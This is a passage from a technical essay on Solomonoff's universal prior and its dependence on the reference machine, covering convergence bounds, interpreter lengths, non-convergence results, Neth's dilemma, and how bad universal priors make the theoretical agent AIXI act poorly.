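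A further bound applies to decisions that each carry a loss between 0 and 1, such as 1 for a wrong guess and 0 for a right one. Hutter proves that the square root of the universal predictor's expected total loss exceeds the square root of the best possible predictor's, which knows $\mu$, by at most $\sqrt{2\ln(1/w)}$. This is 37.2 if $w=2^{-1000}$. If the best possible predictor would make 10,000 wrong guesses on average, the universal predictor would average at most about 18,800. If the best possible total is a million, the excess is at most 7.6 per cent, and if it is 100 million, at most 0.75 per cent.

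If predictors on $U$ and $V$ both converge to $\mu$, they also converge to each other. Their agreement extends beyond the next bit, because $M$'s probability for any event in the infinite future approaches $\mu$'s, as Rathmanner and Hutter note. This convergence holds with $\mu$-probability 1 for every computable $\mu$, but it fails on some individual sequences.

### From bits to observations

These bounds are in bits of log loss, and a small number of bits can correspond to many observations. Suppose hypothesis A is true, and $V$ gives it the same weight as a rival, B. $U$'s interpreter for $V$ is 1,000 bits long, and $U$ gives A only $2^{-1000}$ times the weight of B. If each observation favours A by 0.01 bit on average, A and B become equally probable on $U$ only after 100,000 observations.

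An observation worth 0.01 bit isn't unusual. If a coin lands heads 56 per cent of the time, each toss provides about that much evidence against the hypothesis that the coin is fair. If A predicted every bit with certainty and B treated each bit as a fair coin toss, each observation would be worth a whole bit, and 1,000 observations would be enough.

When the predictor learns slowly, its errors are also small. While it follows B, it loses only 0.01 bit more per observation than it would by following A, so the total excess over 100,000 tosses is still 1,000 bits. Whether the errors are small by other measures depends on what is at stake. Someone who thinks the coin is fair sees no profit in betting a dollar on heads at even odds, but the bet earns 12 cents on average. Someone who declines it on all 100,000 tosses gives up \$12,000 on average.

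The main objection to relying on the invariance theorem is that the error it allows, though finite, may be larger than all the evidence anyone will ever have. A clinical trial with 500 patients, each providing 0.01 bit of evidence, yields 5 bits, enough to change the odds between two hypotheses by a factor of 32. Even a 50-bit interpreter could outweigh the trial. Many questions in history or cosmology can't be settled by running more trials.

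A counting argument supports the objection. There are fewer than $2^{1001}$ strings of at most 1,000 bits, and each can be $U$'s interpreter for at most one machine. So only finitely many machines have an interpreter of 1,000 bits or less on $U$, and infinitely many need a longer one. The same is true for any limit, so no finite amount of evidence is enough for every choice of machine.

However, an interpreter's length is only an upper bound on the difference between two machines. Even if the interpreter between them is 1,000 bits long, the two machines' odds for the hypotheses in a particular dispute may be nearly the same. The objection shows that the theorem alone guarantees nothing about a given set of data, but it doesn't show that the machines people would actually choose differ on that data. The lengths of real interpreters give some idea of how large the difference could be.

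### How long real interpreters are

The computer scientist John Tromp has designed very small languages partly to replace the unspecified constants in this theory with numbers. His *Binary Lambda Calculus and Combinatory Logic* (2006) presents compact interpreters for two such languages and uses them to derive explicit upper bounds on complexity.

Lambda calculus builds every computation by defining functions and applying them to one another. In Tromp's binary version, the code 00 begins a function definition, 01 applies one function to another, and a variable is a run of ones followed by a zero. The shortest complete program is the four-bit 0010, which returns its input unchanged. According to *Binary Lambda Calculus*, Tromp's web page on the language, a machine running this program copies its input to its output. A universal prior based on this machine would therefore give the fair coin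 a weight of at least 1/16.

Tromp entered an interpreter for binary lambda calculus in the IOCCC, a contest for deliberately obscure C programs. The interpreter takes 650 bytes in C, not counting layout, but only 232 bits in binary lambda calculus itself. The programmer Justine (2022) reduced a stand-alone interpreter to 383 bytes and suggested putting it at the front of compressed files so they could unpack themselves. This is a practical use of the prefix in the invariance theorem. Another version, a 521-byte virtual machine, can implement itself in 21.25 bytes.

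Megill's *34-byte Universal Machine* describes a universal machine that Tromp wrote in combinatory logic, a language with only two commands. The machine is 272 bits long, compared with 5,495 bits for the universal Turing machine in Roger Penrose's *The Emperor's New Mind*.

The last column of the table shows how many observations worth 0.01 bit each it would take to offset an interpreter of that length.

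| Universal machine | Written in | Bits | Observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary lambda calculus, Justine's version | itself | 170 | 17,000 |
| Binary lambda calculus, Tromp's version | itself | 232 | 23,200 |
| Combinatory logic | itself | 272 | 27,200 |
| Binary lambda calculus | a 383-byte executable | 3,064 | 306,400 |
| Binary lambda calculus | C | 5,200 | 520,000 |
| Penrose's universal Turing machine | a code for Turing machines | 5,495 | 549,500 |

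The first three rows show how short the description of a universal machine can be, which suggests that an interpreter for one small language of this kind could be written in another in a few hundred bits. They don't measure a distance between two different machines, because no machine needs an interpreter to run its own programs. The row for C does compare two languages, but only in one direction. An interpreter for C written in binary lambda calculus would probably be much longer, because it would have to include the rules of the whole C language.

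Even 5,495 bits is less than 700 characters of text. For languages like these, the constant is small compared with the data that a scientist or a camera collects, but not compared with the evidence from a small trial. Theorists' standards for a reasonable constant vary widely. Hutter counts a sequence of length 100 as reasonable, and perhaps one of length $2^{30}$ (about a billion), but not one of length $2^{500}$.

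### Choosing the machine before or after the data

The theorems apply to two machines that are fixed before the data grows. Someone who chooses a machine after seeing the data can find one that predicts whatever continuation they like.

Take observed data $x$ and any desired continuation $y$. Build a machine $U'$ that responds to the code word 0 by printing $x$, then $y$, then zeros forever. If its input starts with a 1 instead, it runs the rest of the input as a program for $U$. $U'$ is universal, and the probability it gives to $y$ after $x$ is at least

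$$\frac{1}{1+M_U(x)}.$$

If $U$ gives the data a probability of $2^{-100}$, then the rigged machine $U'$ gives a probability close to 1 that $y$ comes next. The less probable the data are under $U$, the closer that probability is to 1.

$U'$ satisfies the bound on log loss despite its disastrous prediction. Its interpreter for $U$ is the single bit 1, so its total loss exceeds that of $U$ by at most one bit on every sequence. Suppose the bit after $x$ contradicts $y$, and $U$ had given that bit a probability of 1/2. $U$ lost 100 bits on $x$ and loses one more, for a total of 101. $U'$ lost only one bit on $x$ but loses 101 on the next bit, for a total of 102. The 99 bits $U'$ saved on $x$ offset all but one of the 100 extra bits it loses on the next prediction.

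That credit is valid only if someone chose $U'$ before seeing $x$. If someone builds $U'$ after seeing $x$, its predictions count only from the next one onward, and it risks a loss of 101 bits, compared with one bit for $U$. The total bound is therefore meaningful only if the choice of machine doesn't depend on the data.

Hutter similarly argues that a hypothesis constructed to fit known evidence tends to be at least as complex as that evidence, so the universal prior automatically penalises such cheating. But this penalty requires a reference machine chosen independently of the evidence. Someone who can also choose the machine after seeing the evidence can give the hypothesis a one-bit program.

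Rathmanner and Hutter acknowledge that for any continuation of a short sequence, some machine predicts it, but they say the choice of machine matters only for short sequences. Hutter describes these as shorter than a typical compiler. However, for any sequence, some machines have interpreters longer than the sequence, so no sequence is long enough to make the choice unimportant across all machines.

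### Conditioning on what is already known

Rathmanner and Hutter respond to the problem of short sequences by arguing that nobody really starts with one. A person predicting the next few bits of an experiment already knows a great deal, and in the extreme case could condition on all of science. They describe two ways to include this background knowledge $y$. One is to give $y$ to the reference machine as an extra input and measure the complexity of each hypothesis given $y$. The other is to put $y$ before the new data and predict how the combined sequence continues. They prefer the first method when $y$ is a partial theory and the second when it consists of earlier observations, but consider the two theoretically nearly equivalent.

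The benefit can be very large. After $n$ observations, the total expected error still to come, in squared Hellinger distance, is at most

$$\bigl(K(\mu\mid x_{1:n})+K(n)\bigr)\ln 2+O(1),$$

where $K(\mu\mid x_{1:n})$ is the length of the shortest program for $\mu$ that may use the observed data. Hutter's example is a sequence that repeats the same image over and over, where the image has a complexity of a million bits. The original bound allows up to about a million errors. Once the image has appeared, a short program can copy it from the data, and only a small number of errors remain possible.

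Background knowledge can shorten interpreters in the same way. If $y$ includes a manual for $V$, $U$ can imitate $V$ with a program that finds the manual and follows it, which may be far shorter than an interpreter written from scratch. This is a good reason to expect that people who share a large body of knowledge and use ordinary programming languages as reference machines will make similar predictions.

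Shared knowledge doesn't always remove the difference between two machines, even when the interpreters between them are short. Suppose $y$ is a record of a trillion bits, and let $W$ be a machine that runs $U$ but flips every output bit after the first trillion, as in the grue puzzle. $W$ gives $y$ exactly the same probability as $U$ does, so the record contains no evidence about which machine to prefer. After $y$, $W$ gives a 0 the probability that $U$ gives a 1. The interpreters between $U$ and $W$ are short because a prefix-free code can express the number one trillion in fewer than 80 bits, and the flipping routine needs only a fixed number more.

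Hutter claims only that conditioning on scientific knowledge $y$ makes predictions less sensitive to the choice among "reasonable" machines. The argument can support this claim, given some account of which machines are reasonable. But $y$ can settle a disagreement between machines only if it led to different predictions about $y$ itself, not just about later data.

New observations can settle those. The two machines have the same loss on $y$, so $W$'s later loss can exceed $U$'s by at most the length of $W$'s interpreter for $U$, perhaps a few hundred bits. If the world continues as $U$ predicts and each new observation provides a whole bit of evidence, $W$ will need only a few hundred observations to predict about as well as $U$.

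## When does more evidence fail to remove the difference?

The convergence theorems hold with probability 1, so there can be individual sequences on which two universal predictors never agree. The theorems apply to uncomputable priors, and the computable approximations people could use may disagree forever. They also assume a predictor that only observes, so they don't cover an agent that acts, which may never collect the evidence that would correct its prior.

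### A sequence on which two predictors never agree

Some prediction rules come to agree on every sequence. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap studied a family of rules that, after $n$ bits of which $k$ were ones, give another 1 the probability

$$\frac{k+\lambda/2}{n+\lambda},$$

where $\lambda$ is a positive number chosen in advance. After 70 ones in 100 bits, the rule with $\lambda=2$ gives 0.696 and the rule with $\lambda=10$ gives 0.682. The difference shrinks to zero on any data, because $\lambda$ stays fixed while $n$ grows.

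Sterkenburg (2018) proved in *Universal Prediction* that for every universal machine there is another, and an infinite sequence, for which the predictions of the two corresponding universal predictors do not converge. A later chapter words the result as if it held for every pair of predictors, but the proof covers only suitably chosen pairs.

The proof uses a sequence $\alpha$ that Hutter and Muchnik (2007) constructed in *On Semimeasures Predicting Martin-Löf Random Sequences*. It is random in Per Martin-Löf's standard sense, meaning that it passes every test of randomness a computation could carry out. For example, half of its bits are ones in the long run. An equivalent definition is that a universal prior never gives the first $n$ bits of $\alpha$ more than a fixed multiple of $2^{-n}$, the probability a fair coin gives them.

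We can read each infinite sequence as a binary fraction, so that smaller numbers lie further to the left. In a certain sense, $\alpha$ is the leftmost random sequence, and a computation can approach it from the left without ever knowing how close it is. There is therefore a lower semicomputable hypothesis $\nu$ that behaves like a fair coin but excludes everything to the right of $\alpha$. Suppose the data so far agree with $\alpha$:

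- If the next bit of $\alpha$ is 0, every sequence that continues with a 1 lies to the right of $\alpha$, so $\nu$ predicts 0 with certainty.
- If the next bit is 1, $\nu$ allows both continuations but gives the 0 a probability above one half.

So $\nu$ predicts the zeros of $\alpha$ better than a fair coin does, and the ones worse.

Now take any universal mixture $\xi$ and add some extra weight for $\nu$:

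$$\xi'=\gamma\,\xi+(1-\gamma)\,\nu,\qquad 0<\gamma<1.$$

This is another universal mixture, so some universal machine has it as its prior. Consider the times when the next two bits of $\alpha$ are 01, which happens infinitely often. All sequences that continue with 00 lie to the left of $\alpha$, so at these times $\nu$ gives the data at least a quarter of the fair coin's probability. Because $\alpha$ is random, $\xi'$ never gives the data more than a fixed multiple of the coin's probability. At these times $\nu$ therefore has at least a fixed share of the weight in $\xi'$, which shifts the prediction of $\xi'$ towards a 0. The coin also has at least a fixed share of the weight in $\xi$, so $\xi$ never becomes nearly certain of a 0. If the share of $\nu$ is never below 10 per cent and the coin's is never below 20 per cent, the predictions of $\xi$ and $\xi'$ differ by at least 0.01 infinitely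 often.

The bound on log loss still holds because $\xi'$ loses on the ones what it gains on the zeros. The total losses stay within a constant of each other, even though the individual predictions continue to differ.

The result is also consistent with convergence with probability 1, because a fair coin gives every single infinite sequence, including $\alpha$, probability zero. But $\alpha$ is a less strange exception than the earlier example of a fair coin that lands heads forever, because no computable test distinguishes $\alpha$ from ordinary coin tosses. Hutter and Muchnik report that a standard textbook contained an erroneous proof that universal priors converge on every random sequence. They constructed a predictor that converges on all random sequences for any computable source, but it isn't universal. They left open whether some universal priors also converge on all of them.

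Sterkenburg observes that two universal predictors each assign probability 1 to their eventual agreement. This is hard to state exactly, because the probabilities that a semimeasure assigns to the possible next symbols can sum to less than 1. So although the failure on $\alpha$ shows that evidence does not always bring the predictors together, it gives no reason to expect them to stay apart.

### Putnam's diagonal argument

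Disagreement is easier to produce among computable predictors, because Putnam's 1963 argument against Carnap applies to all of them. Each such predictor has a diagonal sequence, a computable sequence on which it fails. We build this sequence one bit at a time, writing 0 if the predictor assigns a probability of at least one half to 1, and writing 1 otherwise.

We can construct a sequence that Carnap's rule with $\lambda=2$, also known as Laplace's rule of succession, never learns to predict. At each step we write the bit to which the rule gives the lower probability, or 0 if the probabilities are equal. The rule first gives a 1 the probability 1/2, so we write 0. After 0 it gives 1/3, so we write 1. After 01 it gives 1/2 again, and after 010 it gives 2/5, so the sequence keeps alternating. A person would notice the pattern within a few bits, but the rule only counts ones and never gives the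 correct bit a probability above 1/2.

We could repair the rule by adding the hypothesis "the bits alternate", but the enlarged predictor is also computable and so has its own diagonal sequence. Any computable predictor gives the first $n$ bits of its diagonal sequence a probability of at most $2^{-n}$, and so gives the infinite sequence probability zero. Its log loss is at least one bit per observation, while a computable predictor that follows the construction has zero loss.

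A universal prior avoids this failure because no computation can work out its predictions and use them to build the sequence. A computation can approximate the prior itself from below, but Sterkenburg gives a short proof that none can do this for its predictions. Suppose a computation could approximate from below the probability that the next bit is 1. We write ones until the approximation exceeds one half, which must happen eventually because the predictor learns "all the rest are ones". Then we write a 0 and repeat the process. The resulting sequence is computable, yet the predictor favours the wrong bit infinitely often, which contradicts the bound on its wrong predictions. A computation can still approach the right value in the limit, but its estimates may sometimes move away from that value.

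### Neth's dilemma

Critics object that the predictions of universal priors depend on the machine, and defenders reply that different machines' predictions converge. Another common objection is that nobody can compute these predictions, to which defenders reply that computable approximations exist. Neth argues that the two replies can't be combined, because the approximations need not converge.

Two priors are sure to converge with probability 1 only if they agree on which events have probability zero. All universal priors agree on this because they dominate one another. Computable priors may disagree, because each gives its own diagonal sequence probability zero, while another computable prior can give that sequence a positive probability.

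For example, suppose predictor A follows Laplace's rule, while predictor B starts with probability 1/2 on "the bits alternate, starting with 0" and 1/2 on Laplace's rule. If the data alternate in this way, B soon becomes almost certain that they will alternate forever, while A always gives this probability zero and its predictions stay close to 1/2. Neth cites a theorem by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart that if one prior gives positive probability to an event that another rules out, the first also gives positive probability to polarisation. Polarisation means that, as shared evidence accumulates, the largest difference between the probabilities the two give to any event tends to 1.

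Even predictors as simple as A and B count as approximations of a universal prior. Sterkenburg points out that any computable predictor approximates one, since we can design a universal machine on which a search of limited length finds only that predictor. Choosing the machine on principle wouldn't be enough to remove the difference, because two people could still approximate the same prior in different ways.

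One reply is to accept only approximations that agree about which events have probability zero. These converge, but each gives probability zero to the others' diagonal sequences. They therefore all rule out some computable sequences before any data arrive, which the universal prior was meant to avoid.

Another reply is that the approximations are only instruments for reporting a person's real probabilities, which are those of the universal prior, just as a calculator is an instrument for reporting the digits of $\pi$. Neth grants that this would avoid the dilemma if anyone could have such probabilities. He doubts that anyone could, because a physical reasoner can plausibly represent and act on only a computable prior.

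Using more computing time as more data arrive doesn't help. If a computable rule determines when to stop calculating and make a prediction, the whole procedure is a computable predictor, and Putnam's argument applies to it. Otherwise, people can't carry out the procedure, which was the original complaint.

A more modest option is to average the rival approximations. If A and B each get weight 1/2, the average is computable, and its total log loss on any sequence is at most one bit more than that of the better one. The same method works for any finite list of proposed approximations. But the average has its own diagonal sequence, which some other approximation predicts perfectly, so the guarantee covers only the predictors on the list.

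Neth doesn't think the dilemma should trouble subjective Bayesians, who already accept that a prior expresses personal assumptions. It is a problem for anyone who wants a universal prior to be both usable and free of such assumptions.

### Agents that choose their own evidence

Hutter extended universal prediction to action with AIXI, a theoretical agent that he introduced in 2000. At each step, the agent takes an action and receives a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. An environment is a rule that gives the probability of each percept, given the actions and percepts so far. AIXI combines all lower semicomputable environments in a universal mixture,

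$$\xi(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})=\sum_\nu w_\nu\,\nu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t}),$$

where $e_{1:t}$ are the first $t$ percepts and $a_{1:t}$ the first $t$ actions. The double bar indicates that the agent chooses the actions and the mixture predicts only the percepts. AIXI always takes an action that maximises its expected future reward under $\xi$, with later rewards counting for less. Like the universal prior, it is uncomputable.

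AIXI's weights also depend on a reference machine, but only part of the convergence theorem holds for it. AIXI learns to predict the results of the actions it takes, but not necessarily those of the actions it doesn't take. Similarly, someone who eats at the same restaurant every day learns its menu but not the menu of the restaurant next door.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, used this gap to construct universal priors under which AIXI behaves very badly. They call one of them the indifference prior. It applies to an agent with a fixed lifetime of $m$ steps, and the simplest case has two actions, 0 and 1. The reference machine $U'$ reads the first $m$ bits of its input as a mask $s$ and the rest as a program $p$ for an ordinary universal machine $U$. It flips each action whose mask bit is 1 and passes the result to $U$:

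$$U'(s_{1:m}\,p,\;a)=U(p,\;a\oplus s),$$

where $\oplus$ flips the bits of $a$ wherever $s$ has a 1. Because the input comes from coin tosses, the mask is random, so the flipped actions are random too, whatever the agent does. A one-time pad hides a message in the same way. The percepts have the same probabilities under every policy, that is, every rule for choosing actions, so all policies have the same expected reward. Experience doesn't help, because each mask bit affects only one action and says nothing about the next. AIXI's behaviour then depends entirely on how it breaks ties.

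$U'$ can imitate $U$ with a mask of $m$ zeros, so its interpreter for $U$ is at most $m$ bits long. To imitate $U'$, $U$ needs little more than a description of $m$ and of itself. Leike and Hutter consider $U'$ unnatural because all its programs are longer than $m$ bits and its effect disappears if the agent lives long enough. The case resembles prediction from a short sequence, where there is too little data to make up for a long interpreter.

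### A prior that punishes every experiment

Their other construction, the dogmatic prior, needs only a short interpreter and can control an agent with an infinite lifetime. Choose any computable policy $\pi$, such as "do nothing", and define an environment $\nu$ that gives the same probabilities as $\xi$ while the agent follows $\pi$. The first time the agent does anything else, $\nu$ gives it reward 0 forever, which Leike and Hutter call hell. The new prior is

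$$\xi'=\tfrac12\,\nu+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number. It is a universal mixture, because $\xi$ already includes every environment on the list.

Suppose $\varepsilon=0.01$, which makes $\nu$ 100 times as probable as $\xi$ at the start. As long as the agent follows $\pi$, the two give every percept the same probability, so the ratio remains 100 to 1 after any amount of experience. On a scale from 0 to 1, the expected future reward for deviating is at most 1/101, since $\nu$ then gives no reward and $\xi$ gives at most 1. The expected reward for following $\pi$ is the same as it would be under $\xi$. While this reward is above 0.01, following $\pi$ is the only optimal action. If $\pi$ is to do nothing and the agent expects a reward of 0.02 from it, the agent will therefore continue to do nothing, even if another action would give a reward of 1 at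 every step.

The interpreters can be short in both directions. Leike and Hutter state that the new machine needs $\lceil-\log_2\varepsilon\rceil$ bits to imitate the old one, which is 7 bits here, although the weight of $\varepsilon/2$ in their proof corresponds to 8. The old machine needs a description of itself, of $\pi$ and of $\varepsilon$, plus a fixed number of bits, to imitate the new one. An 8-bit interpreter can add at most 8 bits to the total log loss of a predictor that only observes, but it can determine how AIXI behaves, because following $\pi$ never provides any evidence for $\xi$ against $\nu$. Any positive reward after a single deviation from $\pi$ would refute $\nu$, but the dogmatic prior gives odds of 100 to 1 that deviating would lose all future reward.

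Leike and Hutter apply this to an agent that receives a reward of 1 for each bit it predicts correctly. If $\pi$ gets only every third bit right, its average reward of 1/3 is still high enough for the dogmatic prior to keep AIXI following it, even though random guessing would get half the bits right. The same problem affects any Bayesian agent whose environments can react to its actions, if we can choose the weights on those environments.

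### What remains of the optimality claims

Hutter proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in some. Leike and Hutter showed that every policy is Pareto optimal. For any policy and any alternative, there is an environment that leads both to the point where their actions first differ, and from then on gives the policy a reward of 1 and the alternative 0 at every step. The alternative therefore does worse in at least one environment.

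Shane Legg and Hutter proposed a measure of intelligence that averages a policy's expected reward over all environments, weighted by a universal prior. AIXI is guaranteed the highest possible score only if it uses the same prior as the measure. An AIXI with a dogmatic prior can score arbitrarily close to the minimum. Any computable policy, even "do nothing", can score arbitrarily close to the maximum if the measure uses a suitable universal prior. Leike and Hutter concluded that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence that depends on the choice of reference machine.

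*From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes AIXI as optimal in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward under AIXI's own prior. This is correct, but it is equally true of an AIXI whose dogmatic prior makes it do nothing. The paper also calls the universal prior mathematically motivated rather than arbitrary, but that doesn't settle which universal prior to use.

Young notes that bad decisions don't contradict the guarantees for prediction, because the error bounds are finite but can be arbitrarily large. This explanation fits the indifference prior well. With the dogmatic prior, the agent can still decide badly when the bound is small and its predictions about its own path are accurate, because nothing it sees is evidence about the actions it avoids.

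A natural standard for such an agent is that it should eventually act as well as possible in every computable environment. According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), AIXI was once conjectured to meet this standard, but it doesn't in general, because it can fail with bad universal priors such as the dogmatic one. Leike and Hutter trace the failure to a lack of exploration. An agent that discounts future rewards has to start exploiting its knowledge while it still relies heavily on its prior, so it never tests the prior's errors.

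The remedy is to make the agent explore more than its prior recommends. Tor Lattimore's agent BayesExp (2013) does this, and its average shortfall from the best possible value tends to zero in every computable environment, whatever the reference machine. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) proves a stronger result for an agent that takes a random action at a small fixed rate and otherwise chooses the action with the highest predicted reward. For any chosen $\varepsilon$, with suitable settings, the agent's shortfall eventually stays below $\varepsilon$ with probability 1. No deterministic policy, including AIXI's, can achieve this in all computable environments when $\varepsilon$ is below 1/4.

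Kim and Lee's theorem requires a grain of truth, which means that the hypotheses the agent uses to predict its own future rewards must include the correct rule for them. Those rewards depend on the agent's later actions, and so on its later predictions. As long as the correct rule has some positive weight, the size of that weight doesn't matter in the limit. One way to satisfy the grain-of-truth condition is to use a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about machines that can themselves consult it.

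Exploration also carries a risk that these guarantees don't measure. BayesExp has to try actions that it rates as very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. Both guarantees compare the agent with the best policy from its current situation, not from the start. If an experiment leads into a trap where every action gives reward 0 forever, the agent's shortfall is zero from then on, because no policy could do better there. Leike and Hutter mention one class of environments in which a Bayesian agent needs no extra exploration. These environments have no permanent traps, and the agent plans further ahead as time passes, so it can test its prior and recover from the results.

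## Can one machine or one weighting be singled out on principle?

Since evidence doesn't always bring two machines into agreement, it would help to have a principle that picks one machine, or one set of weights, in advance. The principle would have to settle how fast the weights decrease and which hypotheses get the large ones. One proposal settles the rate of decrease, up to a constant factor. The attempts to settle which hypotheses get the large weights all depend on choosing a language, an encoding or another machine, and that choice is no easier to justify than the choice of a reference machine.

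### The largest weights a computation can approximate

Hutter (2006), in *On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction*, gives hypothesis number $i$ on the list the weight

$$w_i=2^{-K(i)},$$

where $K(i)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of the number $i$. The programs that define $K$ form a prefix-free code, so by Kraft's inequality the weights add up to at most 1. They are also lower semicomputable, because a longer search may find a shorter program for $i$ but never loses the ones it already has.

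Up to a constant factor, no other lower semicomputable weights are larger. Take any such weights $v_i$. A version of the Kraft-Chaitin procedure gives entry $i$ a code word of about $-\log_2 v_i$ bits. A program that runs this procedure, followed by the code word, outputs $i$. Therefore

$$K(i)\le -\log_2 v_i+K(v)+c,$$

where $K(v)$ is the length of the shortest program that approximates the weights $v$ from below, and $c$ depends only on the reference machine. If $K(v)+c$ is 500 bits, then $2^{-K(i)}$ is at least $2^{-500}$ times $v_i$, however far down the list $i$ is.

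This is consistent with the earlier result that any positive prior can be made flatter. The flattened weights still exist, but the inequality shows that they are not lower semicomputable. The earlier construction divides each weight by the square root of the tail that follows it. Here, a computation can approximate the tail only from below, and as the estimate rises, the quotient falls.

The weights decrease almost as slowly as possible. Hutter notes that $K(n)$ is at most $\log_2 n+2\log_2\log_2 n$ plus a constant, and that $2^{-K(n)}$ is at most $1/n$ for all but a vanishing fraction of numbers. The weights don't decrease steadily, because some large numbers have short descriptions. For example, $2^{1000}$ can be described in far fewer than 1,000 bits.

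Changing the machine changes the $n$th largest weight by at most a constant factor, which is the same for every $n$. Suppose every weight on machine $V$ is at least a thousandth of the corresponding weight on $U$. Then the $n$ heaviest entries on $U$ each have a weight on $V$ of at least a thousandth of the $n$th largest weight on $U$, so the $n$th largest weight on $V$ is at least that large. Swapping the machines gives a bound in the other direction.

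Requiring the largest weights still allows any computable reordering of the list, including one that puts "four zeros and then ones" ahead of "zeros forever". If $f$ is a computable permutation of the list, a fixed program can convert $i$ into $f(i)$, and another can convert it back, so $K(f(i))$ and $K(i)$ differ by at most a constant. The weights $2^{-K(f(i))}$ are therefore also the largest up to a constant factor.

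Hutter also defends these weights by the error bound they give. The bound on a predictor's total error is proportional to $K(\mu)$, the complexity of the true hypothesis, and any other "reasonable" weights, meaning weights that a short program can approximate, can improve it by at most a constant. But a weighting that needs a million-bit program on one machine may need only a few bits on another, so the choice of machine also determines which weightings are reasonable. The requirement doesn't exclude any universal prior either, since Sterkenburg proved in 2017 that each can be written with weights of this kind.

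### Invariance under a change of description

A second argument for the weights $2^{-K}$ is that, unlike many older attempts at a neutral prior, they don't depend on how someone describes the hypotheses.

Suppose a coin lands heads with unknown probability $\theta$. If we spread probability evenly over the values of $\theta$ between 0 and 1, the probability that $\theta$ is below 1/4 is 1/4. Someone else might describe the same coin by $\sqrt\theta$ and spread probability evenly over the values of $\sqrt\theta$ instead. They would put the probability that $\theta$ is below 1/4 at 1/2, because $\theta$ is below 1/4 exactly when $\sqrt\theta$ is below 1/2.

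The way outcomes are grouped causes a similar problem. Suppose an urn contains black, white and coloured balls in unknown proportions. If all possible proportions are equally likely, the probability that more than half the balls are black is 1/4. It rises to 1/2 if we distinguish only black from non-black and treat every share of black as equally likely. Hutter points out that, within the standard family of priors for such problems, only one gives consistent answers however the colours are grouped. That prior is improper, and after a single black ball it assigns probability 1 to the next ball being black.

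His alternative gives each computable value of $\theta$ the weight $2^{-K(\theta)}$ and every other value zero. If a computable one-to-one function $f$ translates one description into another, a program for either description followed by a program for $f$ or its inverse yields the other. The two complexities therefore differ by at most about the length of the longer translation program, and the weights differ by at most a constant factor.

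For a grouping, many detailed descriptions $x$ correspond to one coarse description $y=f(x)$, and the weights of all of them add up:

$$\sum_{x:\,f(x)=y}2^{-K(x)}.$$

This sum is a lower semicomputable weighting of the coarse descriptions, so it can't exceed $2^{-K(y)}$ by more than a constant factor. It also can't be much smaller, because a program given $y$ can search for the first $x$ with $f(x)=y$, and that $x$ alone contributes about $2^{-K(y)}$.

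The weights $2^{-K(\theta)}$ also solve a problem with uniform densities. If the prior is uniform over the proportion $\theta$ of ravens that are black, then "all ravens are black" has probability zero, and it stays at zero however many black ravens are observed. Hutter considers a prior that puts half its probability on $\theta = 1$ and spreads the rest evenly. After 100 black ravens, "all ravens are black" then has probability 101/102. The weights $2^{-K(\theta)}$ likewise give positive probability to every computable value of $\theta$, including 1/2 and 1/6.

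However, the invariance is too weak to single out a machine. Hutter claims it only for simple transformations and only up to a constant factor, and he lists these constants and the dependence on the machine among the remaining problems. Flipping every bit from the fifth onwards reverses the prediction in the example with three code words, yet the prior counts as invariant under this flip because it is a simple transformation.

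The proof also works for every universal machine, including machines rigged to give a favourite hypothesis a short program, so all these weightings share the property it establishes.

### Indifference over the input

Solomonoff's own construction seems to avoid any choice of weights, because it treats all inputs of the same length alike.

The effect of this rule depends entirely on the machine that reads the input. If the machine copies its input, its prior is the fair coin, and a predictor that uses this prior never learns. The no-free-lunch theorems show that no learning method is better than another on average over all possible data. These theorems assume a uniform distribution, as Solomonoff's construction does, but Hutter explains that a universal machine transforms it into a prior from which a predictor can learn.

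Choosing a machine therefore plays the same role for the input bits as choosing between $\theta$ and $\sqrt\theta$ does for the coin. In the example with three code words, indifference between inputs gives no reason to prefer the original machine or the swapped one, because the input strings have no meaning until a machine interprets them.

### Small machines and short interpreters

Perhaps the reference machine should be the smallest universal machine. Engineers and logicians compete to build small ones, and a machine with few parts has little room for a built-in million-bit string.

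But a machine's size depends on how we describe it. We might count the states and symbols of a Turing machine, or the bits of a program in lambda calculus or combinatory logic, and a different machine can be smallest under each count. For any universal machine $V$, there is also a description language that gives $V$ a one-bit name and needs at least two bits for everything else, which makes $V$ the smallest machine in that language. To rule the language out as unnatural, we need a standard for which description languages are natural, and that is the kind of standard we were looking for.

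Leike and Hutter discuss a related proposal from an earlier book by Hutter. The proposal accepts a machine only if a short program on the reference machine can interpret it, and perhaps only if the reverse also holds. This should prevent anyone from giving tiny programs to very complicated hypotheses. For example, it excludes a machine that prints a million random bits in response to a one-bit program, because any ordinary machine needs about a million bits to imitate that machine.

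Leike and Hutter object that requiring a short interpreter on a reference machine $R$ only moves the choice to $R$. Suppose we accept every machine whose interpreter on $R$ has at most 1,000 bits. If $R$ is an ordinary machine, the rigged machine is unacceptable. If $R$ is the rigged machine, both are acceptable, since the rigged machine can imitate the ordinary one after reading a single bit. We might justify $R$ by asking for a short interpreter for it on another machine $S$, but then we would have to justify $S$.

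The proposal also accepts some machines that it should exclude. The dogmatic prior, which can make an agent do nothing forever, comes from a machine whose interpreters are short in both directions.

The convergence theorems hold for all universal priors, so any argument for one machine must rely on more than these theorems. Sterkenburg allows that such an argument may succeed, but suspects it would amount to an argument for particular inductive assumptions.

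### A random walk from machine to machine

The regress might end if machines could be compared with one another without using any of them as the standard. Müller tried this in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* by having all universal machines emulate each other at random.

Müller starts by comparing a good machine with a bad one. If the bad machine's input is 0, it prints a string $s$ of a million random bits. If the input starts with 1, it runs the good machine on the rest. The good machine gives $s$ a probability of about $2^{-1{,}000{,}000}$, while the bad machine gives it more than 1/2. The bad machine needs only one bit to imitate the good one, but the good machine needs about a million bits to imitate the bad one. Müller conjectured that unnatural machines are typically hard to imitate.

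A random walk on universal machines makes the idea quantitative. After a universal machine $C$ reads one random bit, the way it treats the rest of its input defines another machine, $C_0$ or $C_1$ depending on the bit. At least one of these is universal. If both are, the walk moves to each with probability 1/2, and if only one is, the walk moves to that one with certainty. Repeating this step produces an endless sequence of universal machines.

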